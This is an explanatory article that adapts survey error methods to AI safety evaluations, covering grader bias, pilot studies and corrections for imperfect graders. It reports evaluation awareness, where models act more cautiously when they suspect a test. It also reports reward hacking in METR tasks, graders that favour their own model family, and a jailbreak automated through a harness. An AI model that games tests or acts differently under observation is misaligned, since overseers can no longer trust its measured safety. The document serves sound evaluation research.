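# Correcting AI Safety Evaluations for Systematic Bias with Survey Error Methods

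## How surveys go wrong and how safety evaluations compare

A behavioural evaluation tests an AI model in set situations to estimate how often it behaves in an unwanted way. The evaluator sends the model hundreds or thousands of prompts (questions or instructions, sometimes with tools and a simulated workplace), counts the bad responses and publishes a rate. Similarly, an opinion pollster questions several hundred people and publishes an estimate for millions. Both estimates often come with a margin of error, which mainly covers sampling, or how far the result might have moved if chance had picked other respondents or prompts. The margin doesn't account for people the pollster couldn't reach, a question that some respondents misread, or a scoring rule that counts harmful answers as safe.

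The blog post *Survey Statistics* recounts that Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman put the real error of election polls at about twice the stated margin. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) finds that published intervals for AI evaluations reflect, at best, variation across repeated samples at identical settings, and proposes a framework of "total evaluation error" modelled on survey researchers' "total survey error".

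The grader, also called a judge, is the person or model that labels each response as acceptable or not. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests models across 12 hazard categories, from hate speech to violent crime. Its first version used a panel of graders to decide whether each response was safe. In red teaming, by contrast, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red team that succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts has shown that failures exist and roughly how hard they are to find, but ordinary users would not encounter failures at that 40% rate.

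Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that the most capable models can often recognise tests, and that evaluation results lose their validity if models behave differently under test than in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, mentioning it and changing behaviour because of it are separate events. An evaluator who sees only what the model mentions can easily misjudge whether it recognised the test or changed its behaviour.

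### One poll, from target population to published figure

Total survey error is the framework that lists every source of difference between a survey estimate and the true value. It grew out of a gap in sampling theory. From 1934, Jerzy Neyman worked out how precisely a random sample can describe a finite population, but his results held only if every other kind of error was very small. Lyberg's *Total Error* (2019) describes how Neyman's early followers had to promote probability sampling while critics were already questioning that assumption. In 1944, W. Edwards Deming listed 13 factors that affect the usefulness of a survey, though he left out coverage error. Morris Hansen and colleagues at the US Census Bureau then built statistical models of the errors. They used a 1961 model to show that interviewers were an important source of error in the census, so the Bureau switched to forms that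 households completed themselves and returned by mail, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001).

There is no agreed list of survey errors. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, observes that every major account since Deming has produced a different taxonomy. The usual taxonomy follows the steps of a survey, from the population being studied to the published estimate. For example, an October 2012 poll of 609 people in Tennessee found 63.4% support for the Republican presidential candidate, who won 60.4% of the vote. The three-point difference could have entered at any of several steps.

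The target population was the people who would vote in Tennessee. No list of them exists before election day, so a pollster works from a substitute called the sampling frame, such as a list of telephone numbers or the voter register. People missing from the frame cannot be selected, however many calls the pollster makes, and the result is coverage error. In a 1997 comparison that the Federal Committee cites, about 6% of Americans aged 16 and over who had left school lived in homes without a telephone, as did about 10% of children under 11.

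Who from the frame ends up in the sample then depends on chance. For a simple random sample of 609 people, the standard formula gives a margin of error of 3.8 points either way, so sampling error alone could explain the Tennessee miss. It is impossible to tell from one poll and one election whether the pollster had a flawed method or bad luck.

Some people selected for a survey refuse, some are never at home, and others answer most questions but skip one. The missing answers don't bias the estimate if they resemble the ones the pollster got. Bias comes from differential nonresponse, where whether people answer is related to what they would have said. For example, one candidate's supporters might be discouraged that week and hang up more often.

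Measurement error arises when respondents answer the questions. Wording alone can change a result substantially. In the 2008 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, 25.4% of respondents wanted more government spending on "welfare" and 70.2% wanted more on "assistance to the poor". Smith doubts that this is error, because the two questions may correctly measure related but different things. In that case, the mistake is to read one as the other. People also shade their answers. They admit to more undesirable behaviour on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer.

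Processing errors, such as a mistyped code or a bad rule for handling vague answers, come after the interviews, and adjustment error comes last. Pollsters weight their respondents to match the electorate they expect, which can correct earlier errors, but a wrong guess about who will vote adds a new one.

### Why a bigger sample does not help with bias

All these errors come in two forms. Bias keeps the same direction when the pollster repeats the survey, and does not shrink as the sample grows. Variance changes from one repetition to the next, and averaging reduces it. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, a textbook treatment, suggests imagining 1,000 repetitions of one survey: the distance from the average of the 1,000 results to the truth is the bias, and the scatter of the results around their own average is the variance. The usual measure of total error combines them:

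mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the whole three-point miss in Tennessee was bias, so that bias² is 9. With 609 respondents, the variance is about 3.8 (in squared percentage points), so the mean squared error is 12.8 and its square root, the typical size of a miss, is 3.6 points. If the pollster questioned 6,090 people in the same way, the variance would fall to 0.4, but the typical miss would fall by only half a point, to 3.1. The stated margin would shrink much more, from 3.8 points to 1.2. If both polls came out at 63.4%, the smaller poll's range of 59.6% to 67.2% would include the true 60.4%, but the larger poll's range of 62.2% to 64.6% would exclude it.

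Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the same effect with AI data. They used PRISM, a set of conversations in which people rated every language model response, so the true average rating was known. They drew samples that included responses users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed them as if they were random. This is a mild version of what happens when a company chooses conversations to review based on complaints. When 5% of the responses were sampled, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample was only about 0.03. Even so, the bias persisted as the number of labels grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

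Correcting for bias can make an estimate less accurate. The correction is itself an estimate, and its variance can add more error than the bias it removes. The Federal Committee describes a survey of US college graduates whose analysts had measured response bias on 500 of about 12,000 respondents. The analysts advised against correcting the published figures because a correction based on so few cases would have added a lot of noise. They recommended using 99% confidence intervals instead of 95% for the estimates most exposed to error.

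Lyberg writes the formula out by source, with terms for specification (asking about the wrong thing), frame, measurement, nonresponse, processing and modelling:

mean squared error = (B_spec + B_frame + B_meas + B_nonresp + B_proc + B_model)² + (Var_sampling + Var_meas + Var_proc + Var_model) + covariance terms

The biases add up before the squaring, so they can cancel. If an evaluation's prompts are too tame, lowering the measured rate of misbehaviour by two points, and its grader is too strict, raising it by two, the published rate is right by accident. Fixing only the grader would make it wrong. In *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026) found similar offsetting errors in the values that statisticians fill in for people who did not answer a major US income survey.

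### The same errors in a safety evaluation

A poll samples people, while a behavioural evaluation samples interactions with a model, each of which might be one task or one whole conversation. One model can therefore supply thousands of sampled units. Kawano and colleagues treat the complete set of such interactions as the population and its average outcome as the quantity to estimate. A set of 5,000 graded interactions is thus a reasonably large sample of one model's behaviour, but for claims about AI models in general it is a sample of one. It may not describe the next version of the same model either. The effective sample size can also be smaller than 5,000 when interactions are similar, because fifty rewordings of one scenario carry less information than fifty different scenarios, just as fifty interviews on one street provide less information about a city than fifty spread across it.

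The population also has to be defined. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar items the benchmark might have contained. For safety, the population of interest usually extends beyond both, to the interactions the model will have once people use it. An evaluation's target quantity is the exact rate it is meant to estimate, for a specified behaviour, system and population of interactions.

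The table pairs each survey error with its counterpart in AI safety evaluations. The last column gives Lyberg's rating of the risk in a typical survey, which may not be the same for AI.

| Error source | In a poll | In a behavioural evaluation | Survey risk: variance / bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The question misses the concept | The test records a behaviour other than the one in the target quantity | Low / high |
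| Coverage (frame) | Voters missing from the list | Interactions the prompt set could never include, such as week-long tasks or rare languages | Low / high |
| Sampling | Which 609 people chance picked | Which prompts chance picked, and which of its possible responses the model gave | High / low |
| Nonresponse | Refusals, unanswered calls, skipped questions | Crashed or discarded runs, responses no grader could score, unpublished results | Medium / high |
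| Measurement | Wording, interviewers, shaded answers | Prompt wording and settings, grader mistakes, a model that recognises the test | High / high |
| Processing | Coding and data entry | Faulty scripts for extracting and scoring answers | High / high |
| Adjustment (modelling) | Weights based on a wrong picture of the electorate | Reweighting or grader corrections based on wrong assumptions | High / high |

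When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal is often the behaviour the evaluator wants to count. Treating it as missing data, like a person's refusal to answer a pollster, would discard the result.

The measurement row probably deserves the most attention. Like survey interviewers, graders each have a consistent bias, which can depend on who is answering. *RADAR* (2025) describes AI graders that reach systematically different verdicts on identical cases and miss more harmful responses when the model under test comes from their own family. Similarly, in surveys, answers to questions about race vary with the race of both the interviewer and the respondent.

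Evaluation awareness resembles the way survey respondents shade their answers. Meyer and colleagues compared the US income survey with administrative records and traced most of the bias to people who received government benefits but failed to report them. Nonresponse, the traditional worry, mattered less. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, offers suggestive evidence that awareness affects AI behavior. Among DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes on hazardous tasks, 24% were unsafe when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the rest. The gap may overstate the effect of awareness, because an obvious hazard could both raise suspicion and make refusal easier. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid, and poured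 it.

### Where the comparison breaks

People who are asked the same question repeatedly will remember their earlier answers, but a model that keeps no memory between sessions answers afresh each time. Random variation between a model's answers is therefore easy to reduce by averaging repeated runs. If a model misbehaves on a given prompt with probability p, a single run is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p), as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) sets out. The variance is greatest when p is one half, where the standard error (the typical distance of the estimate from p) is 50 percentage points after one run and 10 points after 25 independent runs. Survey researchers have tried since the 1960s to measure the same kind of variation by interviewing people twice, but Lyberg notes that the basic schemes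 did not work as intended. Repeated runs do not correct errors caused by a badly chosen prompt or a lenient grader.

Evaluators can also run identical copies of a model and change a single detail between them, such as a line suggesting that nobody is monitoring the conversation. A survey experimenter has to compare two groups of different people and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar.

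An evaluator with enough access may be able to examine a model's internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, could distinguish test-like from deployment-like situations. Pollsters cannot check a voter's claim to be undecided this way, and many outside evaluators cannot examine a model this way either, because they see only its responses.

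These differences favour the evaluator, but training puts the evaluator at a disadvantage because the model may have learned from the test itself or from material about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which further training on synthetic documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned recognising a test. The polling equivalent would be an electorate that had studied the pollster's methods before being polled.

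The election gave the Tennessee pollster, and everyone else, the true figure within weeks. An outside measurement of the truth that people can check estimates against is called an anchor, and most safety evaluations have none. Many surveys have no election to check against either, so their producers rely on administrative records instead. In the 1980s the US Energy Information Administration regularly compared its fuel survey with Department of Transportation records and consistently found a bias of 4%. When the gap later grew to 7%, its staff investigated and discovered new types of company making gasoline by methods the survey did not cover. The records were an imperfect anchor, but they exposed a coverage error that the survey's own data could not have revealed.

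The nearest equivalent for AI is deployment traffic, which is mostly available only to developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a limited example of its use. Beam's developer counted how often the model remarked that it was in a test, both in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The levels were similar except in an evaluation built from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. This comparison helps check whether the tests look realistic, but it does not show whether the measured rate of misbehaviour is correct. The developer also concedes that a model can recognise a test without remarking on it.

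### What survey researchers leave unmeasured

Survey research does not have its errors under control. In *Total survey error*, Groves and Lyberg (2010) write that researchers can estimate many of the framework's components, but that doing so places heavy demands on a survey's design and most surveys do not do it. Lyberg went further in 2019: "No producer measures error components routinely." The framework also leaves out aspects of quality unrelated to statistical error, such as timeliness and relevance to the user.

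The Federal Committee's reviewers examined 49 analytic reports from US government agencies and found that 92% mentioned sampling error, but only 49% mentioned coverage error and 16% gave a coverage rate. Two-thirds mentioned measurement error, but only 18% cited a study that had tried to measure it. The reviewers had expected better reporting from the 17 agencies, which included major statistical agencies and smaller bodies that run surveys.

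Every component of survey error can be measured where good outside records exist. Meyer and colleagues used more than two decades of linked records to put these components on a common scale for 18 income and benefit variables, which they describe as a first. The bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of the variables, even though the survey is one of the oldest and most rigorously tested in the United States. Where no such records exist, Lyberg's alternative is to control each step of the work so tightly that little bias remains and the variance is a fair approximation of total error. An evaluator can use that approach for processing and, up to a point, for grading, but it is much harder to apply to a model that may recognise the test.

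AI evaluators know less about their errors than survey researchers do. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the noise in leaderboard scores as substantial and its sources and sizes as unquantified, and none of the ten benchmarks in Messing's survey separated out the variance due to prompt wording. Groves and Lyberg see the framework's lasting value at the design stage, when researchers can still weigh errors against costs. For an evaluator, that means deciding before spending the budget whether adding a thousand prompts would reduce error as much as adding a second grader.

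## Stating the target and measuring how far test settings move the score

An evaluator deciding whether to add a thousand prompts or another grader has to know what the evaluation is for and how much changing the test's settings affects the score. The evaluator can write down the purpose in one sentence, and can roughly measure how much the score moves by running a small pilot study before the main evaluation.

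### The target in one sentence

A usable target quantity specifies a behaviour, a system, a population of interactions and a period. An example is "the share of sessions in which the model, running in the company's own coding tool, deletes a file the user did not ask it to touch, among all paying customers' sessions from January to March 2027". A phrase like "how often the model is destructive" defines none of these precisely, so two competent teams could publish very different rates without either making a mistake.

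An evaluation has to define the behaviour it measures specifically enough to count it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, where the model exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Changing the definition of success to exclude these lowered the estimate from the same runs to about 6 hours.

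The reported rate also depends on the unit counted. If a model wrongly deletes a file in one session in 1,000, and sessions are independent, a customer with 50 sessions has about a 5% chance of losing a file. "0.1% of sessions" and "5% of such customers" are both correct, but readers will react to them very differently.

The system being tested is the model plus the software around it, which OpenAI calls the "harness" and which includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying failed steps. A model may complete a long task in a harness that saves its progress but never complete it in a simpler one. Scores also depend on the token budget. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the budget in its simulated hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59%. It was still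 improving at the highest budget tested, so even that result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

The target should specify a time period because developers update models and safeguards, and customers find new uses for the models. A rate measured in January may not apply in June.

### Deployment rates, worst cases and comparisons

A deployment rate is how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. To estimate it, evaluators should use test interactions that resemble ordinary ones or that they can reweight to match ordinary use. Grader mistakes and evaluation awareness also affect the estimate, which can be too high or too low.

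When the target is the worst case under attack, the evaluation should estimate what a specified attacker could achieve with specified resources. Reweighting the prompts towards typical customers would only make that estimate worse. The main danger is that the testers missed a better attack. OpenAI therefore recommends testing with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, including any software the attacker might build. The UK institute's red team found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. It then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the jailbreak at every turn. Testers who only typed prompts by hand could have underestimated both the severity of the attack and its chance of success. However, testers with far more resources than any realistic attacker will overstate the danger.

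To test whether model A misbehaves more than model B, OpenAI advises holding the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either one shared harness or a standard set chosen beforehand. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out. If a grader overstates both violation rates by two points, the difference between them is still correct. But a grader that is lenient towards models from its own family also biases the difference, as does a shared harness that happens to suit one model better.

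The guidance covers capabilities, safeguards and comparisons, but OpenAI leaves open in a footnote how outside evaluators should test for misalignment or propensity, which is a model's tendency to do something it is able to do. This is a large omission because most behavioural evaluations are about propensity. The rule of drawing out the strongest performance does not apply to propensity. An evaluator who pushes a model until it deceives someone learns that it can deceive, but little about how often it would do so unprompted. For estimating a deployment rate, a more sensible default is the harness and budgets customers use. Even then, OpenAI cautions that harnesses built for longer tasks may change which unintended behaviours occur, so a rate from short conversations may not hold for week-long tasks.

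### The questions in the test and questions like them

The margin of error also depends on whether the population is defined as the benchmark's fixed set of questions or as all similar questions, a distinction NIST makes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar questions "generalized accuracy."

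Suppose a safety test has 200 scenarios, and a model always misbehaves in 10 of them and never in the other 190. Its rate on this test is 5%, and every rerun will give exactly 5%, so the standard error is zero. As an estimate for similar scenarios, the same 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, because another draw of 200 might have included 6 bad scenarios or 15. In general, if a test has n questions, the evaluator runs each one R times, and p is the model's probability of misbehaving on a given question, then:

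variance for the fixed test = average of p(1 − p) / (nR)

variance for similar questions = variance of p between questions / n + average of p(1 − p) / (nR)

More repetitions shrink only the term containing R. Once an evaluator has run each question a few times, adding new questions usually gives more information about the wider population than rerunning the old ones.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, gives results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models appear to differ significantly on the fixed test but not on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of n) is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed test. An evaluator who claims only that one model beat another on these particular questions can therefore use a narrower interval.

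Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models. A mixed model is a regression that estimates how much something, such as question difficulty, varies across a group, instead of treating each member separately. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. It requires extra assumptions but offers some ways to check them.

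The same models show where the variance comes from, which the average score alone does not reveal. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid logic. Compared with the logic task, their answers to each table question varied less from run to run, but their performance varied more between questions. By the formula above, a tester with money to spare should put relatively more of it into new questions for the table task and into repetitions for the logic task.

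All three benchmarks measure ability, and NIST did not apply the method to misbehaviour. Even generalized accuracy does not measure accuracy in real use, because the "similar" questions are ones that the same authors might have written.

### A pilot that varies several settings at once

Besides the questions, an evaluator chooses the grader, the wording of the grader's instructions and its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A crossed pilot runs every item several times under every combination of these settings. If one grader is stricter than another on all items, the pilot shows a difference between graders. If it is stricter only on questions about self-harm, the pilot shows an interaction between item and grader.

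Psychologists have long used this approach, called generalizability theory, to decide how many raters and tasks an exam needs. The pilot is a G-study, and the projection of other designs from it is a D-study. *Reliability*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, teaches both. Messing adapts them to language models under the name Total Evaluation Error. With N items, V wordings, M graders and R repetitions at one temperature, the variance of the average score is:

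Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(grader)/M + σ²(item×wording)/NV + σ²(item×grader)/NM + σ²(wording×grader)/VM + σ²(cell)/NVM + σ²(repeat)/NVMR

Each σ² is a variance component that the analyst estimates by fitting a mixed model to the pilot data. The "cell" term covers effects specific to one combination of item, wording and grader. The full formula has two more terms for interactions with temperature. Adding items shrinks every term with N in its divisor but leaves the wording, grader and wording×grader terms unchanged.

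A minimal pilot has 30 items, 3 wordings, 2 graders and 3 repetitions, for a total of 540 grading calls. The wordings should share a rubric and answer format, since otherwise they may measure different things. Messing recommends taking the items from the domain where people will use the system and including the benchmark's original wording among the 3.

### What moved the AILuminate score

Messing applied the method to a small part of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, answered 36 of its prompts. Removing three refusals left 141 responses, each treated as one item. Three AI graders each labelled every item as safe or unsafe 8 times for each combination of 5 wordings of the grading instructions and 3 temperatures, which produced 50,760 labels.

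About 94% of the labels were "safe", with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, so the interval for the unsafe rate runs from about 2% to 10%. Treating the 50,760 labels as independent would have given a margin of 0.2 points.

The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Differences between items within the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, the item×grader interaction 16.7%, the wording×grader interaction 12.4%, and differences between hazard categories 4.9%. All other sources contributed 1.4%. These shares apply only to this design, because they depend on how many items, wordings, graders and repetitions are averaged to produce the score.

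For a single label, by contrast, the consistent difference between graders makes up only 0.8% of the variance, and random variation between repetitions makes up 21%. Averaging over tens of thousands of labels removes nearly all of the random variation, but it barely reduces the difference between graders because the design has only three of them.

### Projecting another design

The published shares are enough to calculate the variance a smaller design would have had. The total variance was 3.54 squared percentage points. Graders accounted for 43.8% of that, or 1.55, and multiplying by the divisor of 3 gives a component of 4.65. This means the graders' average verdicts typically differed from the panel's by a little over two points. The table shows the other components, calculated the same way, and then divides all the components again for two smaller designs with the same 141 items, one temperature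 and no repetitions.

| Source of variance | Component | 1 grader, 1 wording | 3 graders, 3 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 4.65 | 4.65 | 1.55 |
| Item within category | 104 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Item × grader | 250 | 1.77 | 0.59 |
| Wording × grader | 6.58 | 6.58 | 0.73 |
| Hazard category | 2.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Remaining noise | about 214 | 1.52 | 0.17 |
| Total variance | | 15.43 | 3.95 |
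| Standard error | | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

Going from one grader and one wording to three of each roughly halves the standard error (Messing projects a 49% reduction) but costs nine times as much. The full design, with 5 wordings and 8 repetitions, would lower the error by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the simplest design.

The components also show that, at least for this benchmark, adding a second grader would reduce the standard error more than adding items. With one grader and one wording, the standard error is 3.9 points. A thousand more items would reduce it to 3.4, and an unlimited number would barely reduce it further. A second grader for the original 141 items would reduce it to 2.9 and require 141 extra grading calls.

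If even that takes too many calls, evaluators could rotate the three graders and three wordings across the items, so that each item goes to one grader with one wording. The same arithmetic then gives about 2.5 points for the original 141 calls. But no two graders label the same item, so it is much harder to see which grader differs from the others, and on what.

Comparing two models requires a different formula, because the one above would overstate some errors and understate others. If both models are tested with the same graders and wordings, the grader and wording terms shift both scores equally and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Interactions with the model remain, such as a grader's leniency towards one of the two.

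### How far to trust the components

The largest component is estimated from three numbers, the average verdicts of three graders. Assuming normality, a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Messing also divides the sum of the graders' squared deviations by three, which is right for describing this panel. Extending the result to other graders would ordinarily mean dividing by two, which makes the component 50% larger. If the target is instead the verdict of this exact panel, the interval should not include the grader term. Messing acknowledges that the intervals are too wide in that case, and in simulations they contained the true value 99 to 100% of the time.

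The three terms involving graders make up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% with any one grader removed, so the result does not seem to come from one unusual grader.

The item term is probably too small, because the 141 responses come from only 36 prompts and four answers to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other. The 94% is an average over four models, so it does not describe the rate in any one deployment. The analysis covers only the grading step, because the graders judged one fixed response per prompt and model. It does not measure how much the models' answers would change on a second run or with a reworded request, which is a separate source of variance.

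The main analysis is also less suited to rare behaviour, because it treats the probability of a "safe" label as a straight-line sum of effects, which works best for rates between 30% and 70%. When Messing refitted the data on a logistic scale, which suits extreme rates better, the graders' share rose from 43.8% to 70.7%. Graders had the largest share in both analyses, but the exact shares deserve little weight. The paper also lists rates above 90% or below 10% among the conditions its simulations did not test, and many safety evaluations fall in those ranges.

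### Testing the intervals and the projections

Messing showed how ordinary intervals fail by simulating evaluations in which graders, wordings and temperatures all shifted the score. With one grader, one wording and one temperature, a 95% interval based on the usual standard error contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items, but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because the interval had shrunk around the wrong number. Sampling several wordings and including them in the model raised coverage to 52%. Doing the same for graders raised it to 84%, and adding temperatures brought it to about 95%. Messing had set the three effects to similar sizes to make each step visible, so the 5% illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate coverage on real benchmarks.

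The same pattern appeared in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses. As the sample grew, the ordinary intervals contained the "true" value less often, while the corrected intervals still contained it 95% of the time. The "true" value in this test was the average over all 3 AI graders and 5 wordings, so the result confirms that the corrected interval allows for disagreement within the panel but doesn't show whether the panel agrees with people.

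MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, allows a stricter check because it has an answer key and needs no grader. Messing compared three ways of spending a fixed budget on a pool of 200 questions. One asked each question three times with the same wording. Another asked each question once, which covered more questions. The third began with a 30-question pilot and, based on its projections, used up the remaining 170 questions before adding new wordings.

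Asking every question three times was the worst choice at every budget, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-guided plan. Asking each question once stopped reducing the error when the questions ran out, while the pilot-guided plan kept reducing it and ended with about half as much. The pilot-guided plan's intervals contained the true value at least 97% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% for the ordinary intervals at the two smallest budgets. Halving the error depends on the question pool being small, though. An evaluator with thousands of unused questions would spend the money on those, and a plan based on the pilot would do the same.

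A pilot seems to be more reliable for choosing how to improve an evaluation than for estimating its margin of error. In the main MMLU analysis, questions account for about 80% of the variance and the terms involving wording for 2.7%. In an appendix analysis with five wordings instead of four and an average accuracy of only 53%, wording and its interaction with the model account for 28.5%. When Messing simulated using the variance components from one kind of model to plan the evaluation of another, the estimates were off by 55% to 154%, but the improvement ranked first was the wrong one only 9% to 13% of the time. An evaluator can reasonably reuse an old pilot to choose which improvement to make, but should run a new one before publishing a margin of error.

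### Stable scores can still be wrong

Suppose all three graders treat a dangerous answer as safe whenever it is phrased politely. They will agree with one another, the grader component will be close to zero, and the interval will be narrow. Adding graders that make the same mistake will narrow it further. The method also cannot detect what the test leaves out. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, which will produce a precise estimate of only part of the problem.

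Averaging can bring a score closer to human judgement when the graders' mistakes differ. On 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, averaging ratings over graders and wordings raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 74.9%. Messing also used 50 model responses about political institutions, where nine people had judged which country each response favoured. An arbitrary combination of grader, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time, and averaging over graders and temperatures raised this to 80.2%.

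The AI verdicts always matched the human majority on the one-third of those responses where they varied least, and matched it 54.6% of the time on the one-third where they varied most. An evaluator with a small budget for human labels could sensibly spend much of it on the responses the graders disagree on. But the averaged verdict was wrong on about a fifth of the responses, and averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the graders make.

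## Correcting for mistakes by the grader

Human labels can reveal a mistake that every grader makes. People label a small share of the responses, and the evaluator compares their labels with the grader's to work out how far to adjust the published rate. The simplest correction comes from epidemiologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

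### The grader as a screening test

A grader can pass a bad response or flag an acceptable one. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly bad responses that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If θ is the true rate of bad responses, the observed rate combines the bad responses it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

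Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it for model graders. The same algebra applies to other imperfect detectors, such as probes for signs that a model recognises a test.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad responses equally often. Suppose the grader labels n responses and gives an observed rate p, and people label m₀ acceptable responses and m₁ bad ones to measure the grader's errors. Then the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

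variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Dividing by J² inflates the variance when the grader is poor. With J at 0.5, the standard error is twice what the terms in the brackets alone would give, and with J at 0.2 it is five times as large. Machine labels are cheap, so n can be huge, but increasing n shrinks only the first term.

### A behaviour that occurs 1% of the time

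Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of interactions and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. The observed rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, even though the grader is right about 97.9% of the responses.

A grader's high agreement with people is therefore a weak reason to trust its raw scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) goes further and advises researchers never to run significance tests on raw grader scores. In Arawjo's simulations, for many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

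With the right error rates, the correction recovers the true rate: (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 1%. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 0.975 instead of 0.98, the estimate falls to 0.43%. At 0.97 it is −0.14%, which is impossible. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less here because there are so few bad responses to miss. Assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 gives 1.13%.

The correction can produce negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of specificity used three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

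In the 1% case, the variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.5 percentage points with about 3,800 human-labelled negatives (acceptable responses), even if machine labels are unlimited and the sensitivity is known. A margin of ±1 point takes about 950, and ±0.25 points about 15,000. Fifty labelled bad responses would be plenty for estimating the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then dividing the rest of the budget to make the interval as short as possible.

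But if people label thousands of randomly chosen responses, the evaluator could ignore the grader and count the bad ones. About 1,500 labels would give the same half-point margin. At this true rate and a sensitivity of 0.90, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs fewer labels than counting only if the specificity is above roughly 99.3%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two ingredients, many machine labels and a few human ones, but doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the grader's rate on all the responses and subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled ones:

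PPI estimate = grader's rate on all responses − (grader's rate − human rate, both on the labelled sample)

If the grader flags 2.9% of a labelled sample and people flag 1.0%, the evaluator subtracts 1.9 points from the overall rate. A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the grader:

PPI++ estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other responses − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

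Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the grader's labels track the human ones, and is about 0.31 in the 1% example. If the grader is useless, the best λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, provided the human-labelled cases are a random sample of those being scored. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to the grader described above, assuming unlimited machine labels.

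| Method | Human labels for ±0.5 points, true rate 1% | Human labels for ±5 points, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 4,030 | 81 |
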